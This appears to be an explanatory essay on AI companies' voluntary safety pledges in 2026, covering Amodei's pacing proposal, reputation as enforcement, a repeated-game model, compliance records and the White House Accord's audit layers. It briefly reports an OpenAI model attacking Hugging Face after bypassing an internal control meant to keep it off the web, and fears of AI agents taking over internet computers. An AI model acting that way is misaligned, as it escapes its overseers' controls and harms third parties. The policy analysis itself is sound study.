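In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI was increasingly able to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet. A slowdown had made little sense in 2023, he argued, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, and divided the work into three steps:

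- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult and would need government support.
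- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Dividing the commitments this way helps address the weaknesses of conditional pledges. One company can admit outside evaluators before its rivals do, because this sets it back much less than stopping a training run. The evaluators can then produce the evidence that rivals need before they agree to slow down. Several companies would stop training runs together.

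Rivals welcomed the proposal within hours. On 12 September Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. In a stag hunt these statements are useful because each company learns that the others say they would rather slow down together. But the companies agreed only in principle, and one that planned to carry on regardless could have written the same posts.

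By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken first steps towards following this framework. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new rules. Unlike a conditional pledge, a legal minimum would also bind careless rivals.

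Amodei's concern about China limits how far he would go. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Internationally, he favours safety talks with China and continued controls on exports to it. In Mowshowitz's summary of the November essay, Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

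Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but a slowdown that long would use up the average American lead of seven months unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had not fully supported his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bauschard asked which capabilities such a lead would involve, how long it would last and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. If a brief Chinese lead would matter little, democratic countries could slow down for longer than Amodei allows.

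### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In a November 2026 dispute with the writer Scott Alexander, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended another way to break the deadlock, in which a company would pause alone and resume if nobody followed. The main difference from Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is that the company moves first. It gives its rivals evidence of its own caution and a limited time to respond, instead of waiting for evidence that they are careful.

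The time limit would also keep a company that made the offer from falling far behind, if Lifland is right that delaying one training run by a few weeks changes little. For the same reason, the company's pause would do little for safety unless others joined.

Karnofsky's objections to unilateral pauses apply here as well. He expects the public to see a lone pause as crying wolf while the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and he expects some rivals to use the time to catch up. He wrote that pausing alone to sound the alarm could be the best option in some circumstances, but he would not commit a company to it in advance. If he is right about rivals, giving the pause an end date limits how much ground the company loses to them. It does less to keep the public from seeing the pause as a false alarm, because a company that resumes work after a few weeks may give the impression that the danger was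 never serious.

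## The case that reputation keeps companies to their pledges

A company that breaks a public safety pledge risks weakening its ability to compete, even if no court can punish it. Researchers who care about safety can work elsewhere. Business customers may doubt its other assurances, and investors may worry about scandals and lawsuits. Lawmakers who were content with voluntary pledges may begin drafting rules. On this view, competition helps keep companies to their pledges, because people who lose trust in one company can go to its rivals.

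Recruits and customers can punish a company that breaks its pledge without punishing its competitors, whereas new laws would apply to the whole industry. The threat of legislation is therefore a weaker deterrent than it looks, because the company would keep all of the gain from breaking its pledge and share the burden of the new rules with its competitors.

### The race to the top

Amodei's argument rests mainly on recruitment. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he wrote, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media exert similar pressure. He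 compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

A company's reputation among researchers could plausibly keep it to its pledges, since few people can do frontier research and a company that keeps losing them to a rival will want to know why. In the earlier inequality, a good reputation raises b, the value of being careful when a rival is not, because the careful company attracts better recruits.

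But Amodei did not name a practice that spread this way or say how many candidates it took, and he runs the company that gains most from this account. Candidates can also reward only what they can see. They can read a published policy, but they can't easily tell whether a company tested its last model thoroughly. And his account explains how companies come to adopt a good practice, but it is harder to keep an expensive one while rivals pull ahead.

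Amodei admits to a tension in the race to the top. The leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A company that believes it can raise standards by leading has a safety argument for staying ahead, which makes it easier to justify not slowing down.

### When breaking a pledge does not pay

Game theorists have a standard way to work out when the fear of losing trust is enough to keep a company to its pledge. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier payoff table, a company gets a = 10 for shared caution, c = 12 for cutting safety alone and d = 4 for a shared race. In a single round, no amount of trust made caution worthwhile.

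Now suppose the companies face the same choice in every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company puts on the next period compared with the present one. If a breach comes to light after k periods and ends cooperation for good, the two choices are worth:

Keeping the pledge: a / (1 − δ)

Breaking it: [c·(1 − δ^k) + d·δ^k] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the pledge is at least as good when

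δ^k ≥ (c − a) / (c − d)

The right side is 2/8, or 0.25. With δ at 0.8, δ^6 is about 0.26 and δ^7 about 0.21, so keeping the pledge is the better choice only if a breach would come to light within six periods. A company that keeps its pledge gets a total of 50. One that breaks it gets about 49.5 if the breach comes to light after six periods, and about 51.6 if it takes seven.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Latest discovery that still deters a breach |
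|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 periods |
| 0.8 | 6 periods |
| 0.6 | 2 periods |
| 0.4 | 1 period |
| 0.2 | None: breaking the pledge always pays |

Secrecy raises k, which makes the condition harder to meet. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how long testers had to examine it or how well the company protects its weights.

Believing that the race will soon end has the same effect, because it lowers δ. Suppose a company with a δ of 0.8 comes to think there is an even chance that somebody will win outright before the next period. Its δ falls to 0.4, and only discovery after a single period would deter it from breaking its pledge. Askell and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may be more like a one-off game than a repeated one. Companies that expect AI to automate AI research within a year or two are closer to a one-off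 game than an ordinary manufacturer is.

The formula also assumes that nobody ever forgives a breach. That makes the deterrent as strong as possible, but it is dangerous when companies can misread each other. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop one error from starting a cycle of distrust. It also matters who does the punishing, because the public suffers too if rivals respond to a breach by cutting their own safety work, while losing recruits and customers hurts only the company that broke its word.

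### What reputation needs

According to Askell and colleagues, reputation gives companies in an ordinary market a reason to make safe products when several conditions hold: companies know how safe their products are, they expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time, and buyers care enough about safety to pay more for it or go elsewhere. The last condition is that buyers can also find out how safe a product is, either before its release or from the harm it causes.

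AI buyers are poorly placed to learn which systems are safe by waiting to see which ones fail. Waiting leaves everyone exposed to those failures, and Askell and colleagues worry that some could be catastrophic or irreversible.

The harm must also fall on the company, through lost sales, fines, lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The 2019 paper gives the example of facial recognition. Microsoft had warned that governments could use the technology to suppress political speech. The people harmed would not be Microsoft's customers, so a company might find that safeguards cost more than the bad publicity they prevent. Microsoft therefore asked for regulation that would make every company invest in safeguards.

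Openness lowers k in the formula, and Askell and colleagues see it as critical if reputation is to support cooperation. They suggest that companies explain their release decisions, let outsiders visit their labs and pay people who find flaws. They also think openness works best when companies increase it in small steps, because neither side can then gain much by cheating at any one step.

### Pledges with penalties attached

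*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a middle way between trust and regulation. In the model, developers race to dominate some area of AI, and each chooses between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. A developer that takes the risk loses its winnings if a disaster happens. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies do well.

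When the risk of disaster is high, developers choose safety out of self-interest. When it is low, everybody gains from speed. At intermediate risk, everyone would be better off if all developers chose safety, but the risky strategy spreads. Penalising every risky developer solves this problem, but suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low.

Han and colleagues let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, with penalties only for those that signed and broke it. This led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalties.

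The result supports voluntary pledges that penalize developers who sign and then cheat. The White House and Seoul pledges had no such penalty. In the model, careless developers also suffer the harm from their own disasters, whereas a real disaster could mostly harm other people.

Two older industries offer some evidence on penalties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), cited by Askell and colleagues, found that chemical plants owned by members of Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. The nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), has a better reputation, possibly because the regulator can impose sanctions. When INPO began, most American nuclear plants also belonged to regional monopolies, so, unlike AI companies, they had little reason to fear losing customers to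 a less careful rival.

### How well AI companies have kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments from 2023. They used a detailed rubric and counted only what companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero on that commitment.

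Some of those 11 may guard their weights well without saying so, but a company's reputation can't benefit from protections that nobody outside knows about. The scores also don't measure how much the pledges achieved, because some companies would have done part of this work anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' safety practices, including practices they have not promised to follow. In the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight developers. None scored above a C+ overall or above a D for its plans to prevent extreme risks from more capable future systems.

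An apparent breach by OpenAI shows how breaking a pledge can hurt a company's reputation, though the damage may change little. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new safety team, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had just resigned, writing publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month.

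OpenAI therefore lost a leading safety researcher to a direct competitor, as the reputation argument predicts. But the breach took ten months to become public, and by then the team no longer existed. The episode did not deter investors for long, either. By September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

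In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments, because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March without details of its safety testing. The letter carried no penalty. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and had published a report on the model some weeks after the release.

### After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

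Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 looks like a natural test of this argument. The company dropped the best-known promise in the industry, and critics such as Mowshowitz accused it of breaking its word to people who had relied on it. Yet Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Basu wrote that the company's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

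This counts against the strongest version of the reputation argument, in which customers quickly desert a company that drops a central pledge. Reputation could still have had an effect, because nobody knows what revenue would have been without the change, and demand for capable models was growing so fast that it could have hidden a considerable loss. Revenue also doesn't measure Amodei's mechanism, which works mainly through recruits, and there are no public figures on how many turned Anthropic down because of the new policy.

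Customers disappointed with Anthropic also had few better alternatives. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already left themselves room to respond to careless rivals, so neither offered a firmer promise on this point. Because a company's reputation depends on how it compares with others, it puts less pressure on companies to keep their pledges when all the leading ones weaken them in similar ways.

Anthropic also announced the change and explained it at length, whereas the repeated-play condition concerns a company that cheats in secret. Openly revising a pledge before it becomes hard to keep probably hurts a company's reputation less than breaking it at the critical moment, so companies can escape a burdensome promise without suffering the full damage. Fear for its reputation may also have led Anthropic to explain itself and to keep some protections unconditional.

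### Sacks's dare and the White House Accord

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead with one. He wrote that the easiest way for them to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would supersede product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

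Sacks had a point, since no law stops a company from slowing down alone, and Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for the government. But his dare does not solve the collective action problem, and companies that agree with each other to hold back products risk breaking the antitrust law that Sacks refused to relax.

He also relied heavily on liability, which works only for harms that a victim can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for. Europe is moving toward greater liability. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove the maker was careless.

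Two weeks after the dare, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

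- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

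The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei called the Accord only "a start", Basu reported. The Accord therefore mostly tests whether reputation keeps companies to their pledges, although the possibility of later regulation could also influence them.

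Part of the White House accord is easy for companies to keep. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of its practices, and that these practices don't always work. For example, the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

The original text set no deadlines, but on 3 December the six signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets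 deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In early December it was therefore too soon to judge compliance, although Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

An outside auditor could make reputation more effective by exposing breaches sooner, but that depends on who the auditor is. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai objects that the Accord does not define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, for instance if one hired the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules,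 but Sacks has made a similar demand. He supports audit standards as long as the auditors have no cosy ties to AI companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), which cited a Bloomberg interview.

Whether reputation keeps a company to its pledge also depends on who sees the audit results. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Recruits, customers and rivals can react to a bad report only if someone publishes it. None of the four layers requires the company to delay or withhold a model because of a bad report.
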